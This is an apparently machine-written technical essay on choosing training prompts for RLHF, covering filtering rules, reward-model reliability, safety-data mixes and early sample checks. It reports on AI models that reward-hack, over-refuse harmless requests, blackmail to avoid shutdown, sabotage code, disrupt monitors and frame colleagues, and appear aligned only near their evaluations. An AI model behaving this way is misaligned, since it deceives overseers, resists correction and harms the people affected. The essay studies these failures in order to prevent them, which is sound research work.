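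All of these experiments used verifiable rewards. The methods are harder to apply to RLHF because PPO often samples only one completion per prompt, and variance can't be measured from a single score. When training its model, ByteDance Seed sampled one completion for each prompt scored by the reward model and four or eight for each prompt with an automatic check. A developer with only one completion per prompt has to filter prompts before training or use a predictor. GPS did work with PPO on Countdown, but the rewards there were also automatic.

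### Six million prompts at ByteDance

With a learned reward, a high score may mean that the policy has done well or that it has exploited errors in the reward model. The best evidence on how much this matters for choosing prompts comes from a ByteDance paper, *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with a million prompts from public sources and human annotators, then collected five million more, mostly from open sources, covering maths, coding, instruction following and creative writing.

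The extra prompts did not improve performance. After PPO on all six million, a model of about 25 billion parameters scored 37.7 on the team's test set, the same as after PPO on the original million. Its test scores peaked at around 3,500 steps and then declined.

To find out why, the team looked at the rewards on the new prompts. Their main reward model compares the policy's answer with a reference answer and returns a number from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known correct answer. For all other tasks, it was the best of several answers from the SFT model, as chosen by a conventional reward model. Some tasks, such as coding, also had automatic verifiers.

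About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which nominally means that the policy's answers beat the references. But when the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse than the references and had scored well through reward hacking, often by using phrasing or formatting that the reward model overrated. The hacking was more common and more severe at higher scores.

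*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found similar evidence in models that handle images. Answers that earned a higher reward after reinforcement learning than after SFT were more likely to involve hacking than answers as a whole.

Shen and colleagues therefore kept the prompts with the lowest scores, a method they call Pre-PPO. They ranked the new prompts within each subject area because typical scores differ between areas, then added the bottom 10% (about 500,000 prompts) to the original million. They argue that these prompts are harder to learn from and harder to exploit.

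They also changed the order of training, starting with coding prompts, then introducing maths, and only later the full mixture. The table shows the effects of the filter and the new order separately, for a larger model of about 150 billion parameters.

| Change | Measure | Original prompts only | After the change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | Harder test set | 34.0 | 35.1 | 1.1 |
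| Filter, with coding and maths first | Harder test set | 34.0 | 35.4 | 1.4 |
| Filter, with coding and maths first | Human ratings | 64.4 | 67.6 | 3.2 |

The filter accounts for most of the combined gain on the test set. The human ratings are the most relevant evidence for RLHF, but raters saw only the combined version, not the filter alone. The overall improvement in their ratings is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01). Among the five categories, only science and maths showed a statistically significant improvement. Creative writing, where it would be most useful to know whether the filter helps, rose from 52.1 to 54.6 (p = 0.09).

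In a separate test on the smaller model, the filter made no visible difference for the first 2,000 steps. After that, the model trained with the filter kept improving until step 4,000 while the baseline levelled off. This timing supports the team's explanation, since reward hacking takes a while to develop.

On the smaller model, overall performance fell noticeably when the team kept the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10%. Shen and colleagues conclude that good prompts are scarce. That is probably right, but the cutoff also changes the training mixture. If training draws evenly from the combined set, the new prompts make up a third of it at the 10% cutoff, half at 20% and 71% at 50%. Some of the decline could come from replacing the carefully built original prompts with prompts from open collections, whatever their scores. The ablations vary only the percentage kept,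 so they don't test whether the lowest-scoring 10% works better than a random 10% of the new prompts.

The low-score rule also removed some useful prompts. In maths and logic, where the reference is a known answer, a high score usually means the policy got the answer right. Many of the prompts removed there had completions that differed only in small details, and putting them back improved overall performance slightly. In creative writing and role-play, the removed prompts tended to have completions that differed widely. The team suspects that learning such broad differences early makes it harder for the policy to learn finer ones later, and reduces the variety of its answers.

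This pattern fits how long each kind of reward stayed reliable. Test scores rose throughout training on tasks with automatic verifiers, and until about step 2,800 on tasks with known answers. They began to fall after about step 2,100 on tasks where the reference was only the SFT model's best attempt. Starting with coding and maths delays the prompts whose rewards become unreliable soonest. So the low-score rule seems best suited to open-ended prompts, and a developer with a reliable answer key has less reason to distrust a high score.

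### Selecting by contrast, agreement and the worst answer

Three other teams, one also at ByteDance, used learned rewards or human ratings to help filter prompts, each with different criteria.

To train Seed1.5-VL with RLHF, ByteDance Seed first balanced the prompts across abilities. The team then had its best internal models write several answers to each prompt, scored them with its latest reward model, and dropped the prompt if the highest score was close to the average. This resembles a variance filter, but it favours prompts on which a good answer is rare. For example, scores of 3, 3, 3 and −1 have the same variance as scores of 3, −1, −1 and −1, but the best score is 1 above the average in the first case and 3 above it in the second. A strict enough cutoff would therefore drop the first prompt and keep the second.

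The rule uses reward model scores for answers written by several strong models, so the spread in scores may come from differences between those models, and the policy itself might give almost the same answer every time. Early in training, ByteDance Seed also reduced the share of prompts on which both the reward and the KL divergence rose quickly, taking the quick rise as a sign that the prompts were too easy. Given Shen and colleagues' findings, it could also be an early warning of reward hacking. ByteDance Seed reports no separate test of either rule.

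Apple's human graders disagreed on about 20–30% of its preference data, usually on prompts that were subjective, difficult or obscure. A reward model can learn little from such comparisons, so Apple trained a second reward model purely for choosing prompts. This model predicts an answer's overall helpfulness as well as the usual preference score, which let Apple check whether the two kinds of judgement agreed. If graders preferred the first of two answers but the model predicted that the second was more helpful, that would count against the prompt. Apple then compared each prompt with others of similar meaning and kept those with the most agreement.

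Compared with the company's previous text prompts, the new prompts improved results by 4% on Arena-Hard and 7% on AlpacaEval, and raised people's overall satisfaction by 1.3–2.0% across locales. The two sets of prompts may also have differed in other ways, so the gains can't be attributed to the selection rule alone.

In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduce Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), a method that judges a prompt mainly by its worst answer. They assume that an unclear prompt produces some poor answers and that its answers vary widely in quality. They sampled 64 answers to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored them with a public reward model, and paired the best answer with the worst. They kept a prompt if its worst answer was above the median for worst answers in both score and length, and if the score gap between its best and worst answers was below the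 median gap.

The filter kept 4,538 of 20,000 WildChat prompts. Training on those alone with DPO gave a win rate of 57.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 48.4% for all 20,000. The filter also worked better than having a much larger model rate the prompts directly, which suggests that some problems with a prompt are easier to see in the answers than in the prompt itself. On HelpSteer2, where people had rated the answers, filtering raised the win rate from 25.2% to 34.6%.

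A small model can help select prompts for a larger one. Selecting prompts with Llama 3.1 8B raised Llama 3.3 70B's win rate from 54.3% to 64.5%, while selecting them by the 70B model's own answers raised it to 67.7%. Shen and colleagues' filter also carried over from their smaller model to their larger one, so a developer with limited computing power can reasonably try selecting prompts with a small model first.

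RIP cut the share of low-quality prompts from 22.9% to 8.9% and the share of unsafe prompts from 12.3% to zero. It removed the unsafe prompts because refusals tend to be short and score low, so the rule treats a request the model should refuse much like a garbled one. A developer who wants to train refusals would have to filter those prompts separately.

### Why the rules conflict

The table uses invented scores to show how differently the rules select prompts. Each of the five prompts has four scores between 0 and 1. The low-average rule, loosely based on Pre-PPO, keeps a prompt if its average score is below 0.5. The contrast rule, like Seed1.5-VL's, keeps a prompt if its best score is at least 0.2 above the average. The worst-answer rule, like RIP's without the length requirement, keeps a prompt if its lowest score is at least 0.5 and the gap between its best and worst scores is at most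 0.3.

| What is really happening | Scores | Low average | Contrast | Worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard request, one good answer | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| Garbled request, four guesses | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| Good answers that the reward model underrates | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| Easy request, good answers | 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | Drop | Drop | Keep |
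| Answers that exploit the reward model | 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | Drop | Drop | Keep |

The low-average and worst-answer rules always conflict on these prompts. A low score can mean that the prompt is hard, that the prompt is bad, or that the reward model is wrong, and each rule is in effect based on one of these explanations. Shen and colleagues distrusted high scores because their policy had learned to exploit the reward model, while Yu and colleagues distrusted low scores because more than a fifth of the prompts in their raw chat logs were of low quality. Both teams may have been right about their own data.

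The training method also explains part of the conflict. DPO learns from any pair it receives, and it can learn something specific from two good answers that differ slightly. Razin and colleagues proved that in policy-gradient training the expected update shrinks as the reward variance shrinks, so a prompt whose answers all score nearly the same contributes little. This is a reason to be careful about using RIP before PPO or GRPO, although rewards can still vary somewhat when the gap between the best and worst of 64 answers is small. Yu and colleagues suggest that RIP could work with other kinds of reinforcement learning, but they tested it only with DPO.

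No rule in the table can distinguish the hacked answers from the good ones, since their scores are identical. The rules also can't separate the hard request from the garbled one. Apple's agreement check might help separate those two requests, if people agree about the single good answer and disagree about the guesses. But it would also remove some requests on which people have good reasons to disagree.

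Scoring prompts one at a time also misses how they affect each other. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems that had a loophole in the reward. They fitted a simple simulator to some of the runs to learn how rewarding a hack on one problem made hacking more likely on others. How often the model hacked a problem didn't indicate how far the hacking would spread. In one setting, many programs passed the example tests but were incorrect, and only a few returned memorised answers for particular inputs, yet the memorised answers eventually took over. The problem that most influenced others was about colouring a grid, and the model's program for it listed the answers to three cases.

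The order of the prompts also mattered. Training on easy problems first, a common choice, led to widespread hacking sooner than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that when the hard problems come together at the end, there are few correct answers left to compete with the hacks. They used the simulator to pick four other orders, and with these it took 96.6% longer on average for hacks to make up half of all completions.

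This seems to conflict with the idea that hard prompts protect against reward hacking, probably because the rewards had different kinds of flaws. Shen and colleagues kept prompts on which the policy's tricks were not yet earning high scores. In the programming runs, the loophole earned reward however hard the problem was, and more reliably than an honest attempt at a hard one. Filters that keep only difficult problems, such as ReNCE's, might therefore make reward hacking worse when the automatic check has a loophole.

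Before trusting any score-based rule, a developer can read the answers to a hundred or so prompts from the top and bottom of the ranking. At the top, the developer should check whether the answers are as good as their scores. At the bottom, a reader can usually spot a garbled request, and a stronger judge can help tell a hard prompt from a reward model that is failing to recognize good answers. If the filter still looks sensible, the developer should train briefly on its selection and on a random selection of the same size and mix of subjects, then compare the results.

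## What happens on kinds of prompts that were left out?

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts, a tiny sample of what people ask a released model. Developers therefore rely on good behaviour carrying over to requests that training didn't cover. This often works for ordinary instructions, but it has been much less reliable when the model uses tools to do things like send emails or run programs.

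### Two ways for behaviour to spread

A developer can put medical questions in the prompt set even if labelers never compared any medical answers. The outcome then depends on whether the reward model, which learned from comparisons on other subjects, scores medical answers well.

If the developer leaves medical questions out of the prompt set as well, the policy's medical answers can improve only as a side effect of training on other prompts. For a small gradient step of size $\eta$ on completion $y$ to prompt $x$, the effect on some other completion $y'$ to a prompt $x'$ outside the set is approximately

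$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x') \approx \eta\,A\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The dot product is large and positive when the weight changes that make $y$ more likely also make $y'$ more likely. The only reward in the formula is the advantage $A$, which comes from the prompt in the training set. Bad habits can therefore spread the same way good ones do, even if the reward model would have scored $y'$ very low.

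If the reward model misjudges medical answers, the developer needs to train it on medical comparisons. If the reward model judges them well but the policy still answers badly, adding medical prompts to the reinforcement learning stage may be enough.

### Other languages, code and customers' requests

InstructGPT provides some early evidence that models can learn to follow kinds of instructions that were rare in training. Its data was about 96% English and contained few requests about code, yet *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the model could summarise code, answer questions about it, and sometimes follow instructions in other languages. GPT-3 could do these things too, but only with more careful prompting. Training probably taught the model to follow instructions using skills it already had from pretraining. The team tested these abilities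 informally and gave no success rates, and the supervised stage may explain much of the result.

Training on a wide variety of tasks wasn't enough to make a model do well on customers' prompts. The InstructGPT team fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two broad collections of public language tasks. On customers' prompts, labelers preferred the FLAN model to the SFT baseline in 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 model in 26.8%, compared with 73.4% for InstructGPT. Public datasets mostly contain tasks with short answers that are easy to check, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing.

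That is a reason to include prompts from the domain where people will use the model, provided the reward model can score them reliably. In Chang and colleagues' test of HelpSteer3, the reward model could not score them reliably.

### Safe in chat, less safe with tools

Models that have learned to refuse harmful requests in conversation often fail to refuse harmful tasks when they act as agents, using tools. *AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared refusal rates on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests for information, and AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks to carry out. GPT-4o-mini and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash refused roughly 90% or more of the AdvBench requests, but only 18.2% and 9.1% of the AgentHarm tasks, respectively. The two benchmarks contain different requests, so tools may not account for the whole gap.

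Agents can also cause harm when nobody asks for it. For example, a user may tell an agent to free up disk space without saying which files matter. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested four models on legitimate but risky tasks, and all four scored poorly despite earlier safety training. They improved greatly after further safety training on tasks of this kind, and 84% of the gain survived a later round of training for helpfulness. The poor initial scores were therefore more likely due to the earlier training leaving out such tasks than to safety training being fragile in general.

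Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own models. In 2025 it had reported that models from several companies sometimes took extreme actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause in Claude 4. The great majority of the data used to train it to be helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat-based RLHF data without tool use. That had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat.

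Alignment improved during reinforcement learning, even in a baseline run without any of the new remedies, which counted against the possibility that training had rewarded the behaviour. The team concluded that training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on expectations from pretraining about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits the explanation, although the rate was still high when the AI was called Claude.

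Later models also have this problem. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases from high-stakes test scenarios, including frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

### Closing the gap

Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of extra training data on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three test scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

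| Extra supervised training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with answers that also reason about values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of those answers | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

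The last row suggests that fixing agentic faults may not require agentic prompts, since in those conversations the user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice without using any tools. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution.

In RLHF, the developer can't supply those answers, so the reward model has to score them above the alternatives when they appear. Anthropic's reward model at the time apparently couldn't do this reliably. When the team used it to choose which answers to keep for the similar scenarios, the result was worse than the 15% they got by filtering with a prompted language model. The team thinks the reward model was poorly calibrated about appropriate behaviour in this setting. Adding agentic prompts to the prompt set would have done little good with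 that reward model.

One of their experiments did change the prompts in reinforcement learning. The original set consisted mainly of harmful requests and jailbreak attempts, with a short system prompt or none. For some of these, the team added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts, and left the user's request unchanged. Although the tools were never useful for the request, scores on the test scenarios improved faster, by a small but significant amount. Because the tools and the system prompts changed together, it isn't clear which helped.

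Kutasov and colleagues also found that training too close to an evaluation can make a model look better aligned than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on synthetic scenarios that resembled the evaluation, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied on the broader methods.

One company ran these experiments on a few invented scenarios, and most used SFT. The team reports similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts with suitable rewards.

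### When a bad habit spreads

Training on one kind of prompt can also damage behaviour on others. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became misaligned in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They used programming problems with three deliberate loopholes, such as making the program exit before a test could fail, and rewarded the models mainly for passing the tests.

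In one version, the team first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the hacks. Two Olmo 3 models then learned to cheat in both of their runs. The table shows how often they gave misaligned responses afterwards.

| Model and run | General questions | Questions about alignment | Chance to disrupt a monitor | Chance to frame a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
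| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

Most of these models' misbehaviour appeared when a scenario gave them a chance to act, so a developer who only asked them questions would have seen little wrong.

The replication supports a weaker claim than the original. Models fairly consistently learned to cheat, but the misalignment varied widely between models and tests. Two GPT-OSS models never learned to cheat from the documents alone. Olmo 7B's overall rise in misalignment was not clearly larger than in a run with the loopholes closed, although its rise on the test of framing a colleague was significant. Some of the misalignment may not come from cheating, since the synthetic documents raised it in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning.

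The set-up is also artificial, because few developers would leave such easy loopholes in every problem and teach the model about them beforehand. However, a model could learn about hacks from ordinary web text.

Remedies have had mixed results. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable, in the hope that it won't associate cheating with being a bad actor. Golechha and colleagues got less clear results from it than Anthropic had, and some of their highest misalignment rates came from runs that used it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents doesn't provide the same protection.

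Harmful behaviour learned on one kind of prompt doesn't always spread to others, either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) rewarded models for harmful answers to requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps of reinforcement learning, the models still gave few harmful answers to plainly worded requests. A safety test in the usual plain wording could therefore miss a model that had become unsafe on requests in another format.

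### Requests to refuse and requests to help with

A prompt set can also leave out requests that the model should refuse, in which case training does nothing directly to discourage harmful compliance. If it leaves out harmless requests instead, the model can easily earn the reward by refusing everything.

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on harmful prompts alone, and it began to refuse harmless requests too. An automatic moderation system scored the answers for harmfulness, so a blank reply to a question about Molotov cocktails would score as well as a thoughtful one, and so would an irrelevant remark that cocktails are sweet. The reward quickly reached its maximum, and the answers became much shorter.

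The team then mixed in harmless prompts and used a learned preference model to score the responses to them for helpfulness. They compared five sets of 2,000 prompts, from 10% to 90% harmful. A larger harmful share made the model safer against attacks but also more likely to refuse innocent requests. Including harmless prompts that look harmful reduced these refusals without making the model less safe. Models trained with SFT or DPO on the same mixes were much less sensitive to the proportions, so a mix that works for SFT may not work for reinforcement learning.

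The ratio of harmful to harmless prompts can determine whether refusing or answering earns more reward. Suppose the policy gets a reward of 1 for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that it can tell the two kinds apart only by one phrase, which is four times as common in harmless requests as in harmful ones. If the prompt set has equal numbers of each, a request with that phrase is harmless four times out of five, so answering it earns more reward on average. If the set has five harmful prompts for every harmless one, the odds are 5 to 4 that a request with the phrase is harmful, so refusing earns more. If no harmless prompt contains the phrase, refusing requests with it earns more whatever the ratio.

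Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones are more useful than the same number of unrelated harmless prompts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) tested this in supervised training by taking the innocent parts of harmful requests and building harmless requests around them. With Llama 2, adding examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. The requests built from harmful ones kept such refusals much lower and improved safety, with far fewer samples.

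*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned two models on harmful prompts, with and without an equal number of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. The harmful prompts were either the hardest half of the pool or a random selection, and the ranges cover both selections.

| Outcome | 3B model, harmful only | 3B model, with look-alikes | 8B model, harmful only | 8B model, with look-alikes |
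|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 0.9–1.1% | 3.4–6.8% | 2.1–3.1% | 5.1–7.9% |
| Refused harmless look-alikes | 90–94% | 52–72% | 74–84% | 30–51% |
| Refused plain harmless requests | 44–55% | 14–19% | 32–36% | 14–17% |

For most assistants this would be a good tradeoff, although both models still refused a large share of the look-alikes. Starting from the hardest harmful prompts kept the number of successful attacks lower, but the look-alikes then reduced refusals less. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a similar tradeoff. Without harmless data, attacks succeeded at most 2.0% of the time, but the models refused up to 54.7% of harmless requests. Adding harmless data greatly reduced those refusals and raised the attack success rate to between 4.0% and 7.3%.

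The same balance matters for agents. Zhang and colleagues built harmful and harmless tasks from the same sequences of actions, such as searching the web and then sending a message, and used them for supervised training. In three models, refusals of harmful AgentHarm tasks rose to between 79.5% and 88.6%, while refusals of harmless tasks rose from almost zero to 2.8%, 5.7% and 12.5%.

A large recent model shows the trade-off in reinforcement learning. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a safety prompt set with five harmful prompts for every harmless one, including jailbreaks, longer conversations and tasks with tools. A judge model rewarded refusing or redirecting harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The safety prompts made up 5% of the training mix for a specialist teacher model, and the released model then learned from that teacher and another trained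 for general capability. Working back from the released model's scores and the reported changes at each stage gives approximately these results:

| Stage | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 86% | 83% |
| After reinforcement learning | 93% | 74% |
| Released model, after distillation | 88.9% | 81.5% |

Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to refuse, and distillation then reversed much of that change. The calculation above would predict more refusals from a set with so many harmful prompts. But Reflection AI reports no run with a different proportion of harmful prompts, so the proportion may not be the cause.

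The harmless requests in that test all concern sensitive subjects, and about half of the conversations are adversarial. The released model answered 87.7% of the clearly harmless requests but only 70.8% of those in a grey area. It refused or redirected only 3.4% of a sample of 100,000 ordinary WildChat prompts, so a developer who measured refusals only on everyday traffic would miss most of the problem.

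### Holding out whole categories

Testing on a random sample of held-out prompts can't show how a policy handles kinds of prompts that were left out of training. If the prompt set has no tasks that use tools, a random tenth of it won't have any either, and if it has thousands, nearly every held-out one will closely resemble tasks in the training set.

A better test removes an entire category, such as medical questions, requests in Spanish or tasks with tools. The developer trains one policy on the full prompt set and another on a set without the category, replacing the missing prompts so that both runs are the same size. For category $j$, the share of the improvement that carries over is

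$$c_j=\frac{s_{-j}-s_0}{s_{\text{all}}-s_0},$$

where $s_0$ is the starting policy's score on the category, $s_{\text{all}}$ is the score after training on everything, and $s_{-j}$ is the score after training without the category. If the scores are 60, 80 and 75, three quarters of the improvement carries over, and the category needs few prompts of its own. A value near zero means that it needs direct coverage, and a negative value means that training on other prompts made it worse. The ratio is meaningful only if training on everything clearly improves the category.

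People or a separate judge should score the policy's responses to the omitted category of prompts, because the reward model used in training may be wrong about that category in particular. To check this, the developer can train a second reward model without comparisons from the category and run reinforcement learning on the full prompt set. If the policy then does worse on the category than it did with the original reward model, the reward model needs those comparisons.

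The held-out categories should differ in form as well as subject. The design of *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) is useful here because it presents the same money-transfer requests under the same rules, with and without tools, so any difference in behaviour comes from access to the tools. Comparing AdvBench with AgentHarm can't establish that cause. For safety categories, the developer should hold out and score both the harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes.

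Running this for every category would take a lot of compute, so it makes sense to start with a smaller model and a few broad categories. The final model can train on most of them, but at least one should stay out of training permanently. Anthropic kept its blackmail scenarios out of training for later models, after training Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios had made the score on them much less informative.

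## What do early sampled completions show, and what do they miss?

A developer can find many of a starting policy's faults before a full training run by sampling completions and reading them. Sampling again from the first few checkpoints shows whether reinforcement learning is removing those faults or making them more common. This works well for common faults on familiar kinds of prompts, but much less well for rare faults and those that develop only late in training.

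### Running the check

The steps are simple, but their order matters:

1. Choose held-out prompts by category, and fix the list before reading any completions. Thirty prompts in each of ten categories is a reasonable start. One or two categories should be kinds of request that the training prompts barely cover.
2. Draw 16 completions of each prompt from the starting policy, at the temperature that training will use.
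3. Begin the run, and sample the same prompts again from several early checkpoints. InstructGPT's run took 500 batches, so checkpoints after 10, 25 and 50 batches would cover its first tenth.
4. Shuffle the completions, hide where each one came from, and have people label the faults.
5. Score every completion with the reward model, and only then compare the scores with the labels.

The temperature controls how much sampling favours likely tokens. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises the odds between any two tokens to the power $1/T$. Suppose a fault depends on a single choice between two tokens and appears 5% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the odds fall from 1 to 19 to 1 to 361, so the fault appears only 0.28% of the time. A low temperature would therefore hide faults that will appear in the completions the reward model scores throughout training. If the released assistant will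 run at a lower temperature, a second, smaller sample at that setting shows what users will get.

Sampling 16 completions for each of 300 prompts produces 4,800 completions per checkpoint. At a minute each, reading them all would take 80 hours. Reading one per prompt takes five hours, and a language model can label the rest, though its labels need to be checked against human labels. When AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, built an automatic monitor for cheating, it revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It then tested the monitor on cases found by hand to estimate how many it missed, and treated the monitor's counts of cheating as lower bounds.

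### What to label

InstructGPT's labelers marked whether an answer attempted the wrong task, broke a constraint in the instruction, invented facts or gave harmful advice, among other faults. These labels are still a good starting list because a reader can point to each fault in the text.

Early sampled completions also made it possible to measure progress on one fault at a time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that GPT-3 made up information 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21% on tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. This compares the base model with the finished one, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from SFT and how much from reinforcement learning. To find out, a developer has to label the SFT model's answers as well.

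InstructGPT also gave long, hedging answers to simple questions and sometimes answered as if a false premise in the instruction were true. None of the four labels describes either fault. The form should therefore have a space for readers to note that something seems wrong, even if they can't say what, and someone should read those notes and create new labels for recurring problems.

Sometimes the samples are better than expected. In 2023, while developing Llama 2, Meta compared annotators' answers with answers sampled from the SFT model on 180 examples. The sampled answers were often just as good, so Meta moved annotation effort from demonstrations to comparisons.

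### Is it the policy or the reward model?

Comparing labels with scores shows whether training is likely to remove a fault or spread it, but only among answers to the same prompt, because some prompts get high scores whatever the answer.

Suppose that 4 of 16 summaries of an article contain an invented detail. Pairing each of these with each of the 12 accurate summaries gives 48 pairs. If the reward model scores the faulty summary higher in 12 of those pairs, it mostly penalizes invention. If it does so in 24, it favors neither kind of summary. If it does so in 36, it mostly rewards invention, a fault that further training would make worse. One prompt is far too few to judge by, so the developer averages this share over all the prompts that have both faulty and accurate completions.

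The average can be misleading when a few faulty answers score very high, as Shapira and colleagues' condition implies, so it helps to check the top-scoring completion for each prompt separately. If 25% of all summaries contain an invented detail but 40% of the top-scoring ones do, training will probably make invented details more common, even if the pairwise comparison shows no problem.

A reward model may also score a faulty summary highly because of something that accompanies the fault. Invented details make a summary longer and more vivid, and the reward model may be rewarding the length. Comparing only summaries of similar length helps to separate the effect of length from that of the invented details. If summaries with invented details no longer score higher, the reward model is rewarding length, and comparisons about accuracy may not be the best way to fix that.

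When every completion of a prompt has the fault, there are no clean ones to compare, but someone can correct a few by hand, changing as little as possible, and score both versions with the reward model. If the corrected versions score higher, the reward model is probably sound and the policy needs help to produce such answers. This is only a rough guide, because the corrected versions may differ from any text the reward model was trained on.

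### Picking the best of sixteen

The same samples can help forecast whether training will improve the policy. For each prompt, the reward model scores the 16 completions. People then compare the highest-scoring one with a random one of the other 15, without knowing which is which. Selecting the highest-scoring completion is called best-of-n sampling, and it optimizes against the reward model without changing any weights.

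If people clearly prefer the reward model's picks to random completions, the policy already writes some better answers and the reward model can identify them, so training can make such answers more common. If people don't, the developer should usually fix the reward model first, although the 16 completions may all be about equally good. To check, people can pick the best of the 16 themselves for a few dozen prompts, and a second group can compare those picks with random completions. If the second group prefers the human picks, better answers existed and the reward model missed them. Otherwise, the policy needs to produce more varied or better answers before any reward model can help.

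The strength of the preference to expect depends on the reward model's accuracy. If scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution, a reward model that ranks two thirds of random pairs correctly has a correlation of 0.5 with quality. The completion it scores highest out of 16 is then about 0.9 standard deviations better than the average completion, and a perfect judge would prefer it to one of the others about 76% of the time. At an accuracy of 59%, that figure falls to about 64%. Razin and colleagues measured similar accuracies, 66.0% and 58.7%, on a policy's own answers. Disagreement among human judges pulls the preference closer to 50%. With 300 prompts, the standard error is about 3 points, so even a preference of 60% would be unlikely to arise by chance.

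Some evidence suggests that this kind of selection predicts well what training will achieve. Shen and colleagues report that RLHF performed only about as well as sampling five answers from the SFT model and keeping the one the reward model ranked highest. The trained model needs only one completion per request instead of five, but the team could have estimated most of the improvement in advance from five samples per prompt. Best-of-five is also a useful target for a finished run. If people prefer the SFT model's best of five to the trained policy's answers, there is probably a problem with the training.

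A good result doesn't guarantee that a long run will go well, because best-of-n sampling stays close to the starting policy. Suppose that each individual completion is rare and that none have tied scores. Choosing the best of $n$ then multiplies a completion's probability by about $n u^{n-1}$, where $u$ is the share of the policy's completions that score lower. Averaging the logarithm over the picks gives a KL divergence of

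$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is 0.81 for $n=5$ and 1.84 for $n=16$. Training can go much further. Matching the log ratio of 9.8 from the earlier 200-token example through selection alone would take nearly 50,000 completions per prompt.

Drawing a few hundred completions for some of the prompts extends the test a little. If the scores of the top-scoring completions keep rising with $n$ but people stop preferring them, the reward model has begun to reward something other than quality. Llama 2's team tracked the gap between the highest and median reward among the samples to measure what training on the best ones might gain, but people still have to confirm that such a gain is real.

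### Choosing a remedy

What the labels and scores show together points to different remedies:

| What the samples show | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Nearly every completion has the fault, and corrected versions score higher | Add demonstrations of good answers |
| Some completions have the fault and clean ones score higher, but training has few prompts of this kind | Add prompts |
| Faulty answers score as high as clean ones, though careful readers prefer the clean ones | Collect comparisons of faulty and clean answers |
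| Readers often miss the fault or disagree about it, but a program or a source document can settle it | Change the reward |

If only some completions have a fault, those without it score higher, and the prompt set already covers the category of prompts where it appears, the developer can rely on training to correct it and check for it at later checkpoints.

The last row covers at least two kinds of problem. If the policy often gives three career ideas when asked for five, a program can count the ideas, which is cheaper and more reliable than collecting thousands of comparisons. If the policy invents details in summaries, readers who have only the summary may prefer the invented version, and collecting more of their comparisons would train the reward model to score it higher. Those readers need the source document, or the reward needs a separate check of each claim against it.

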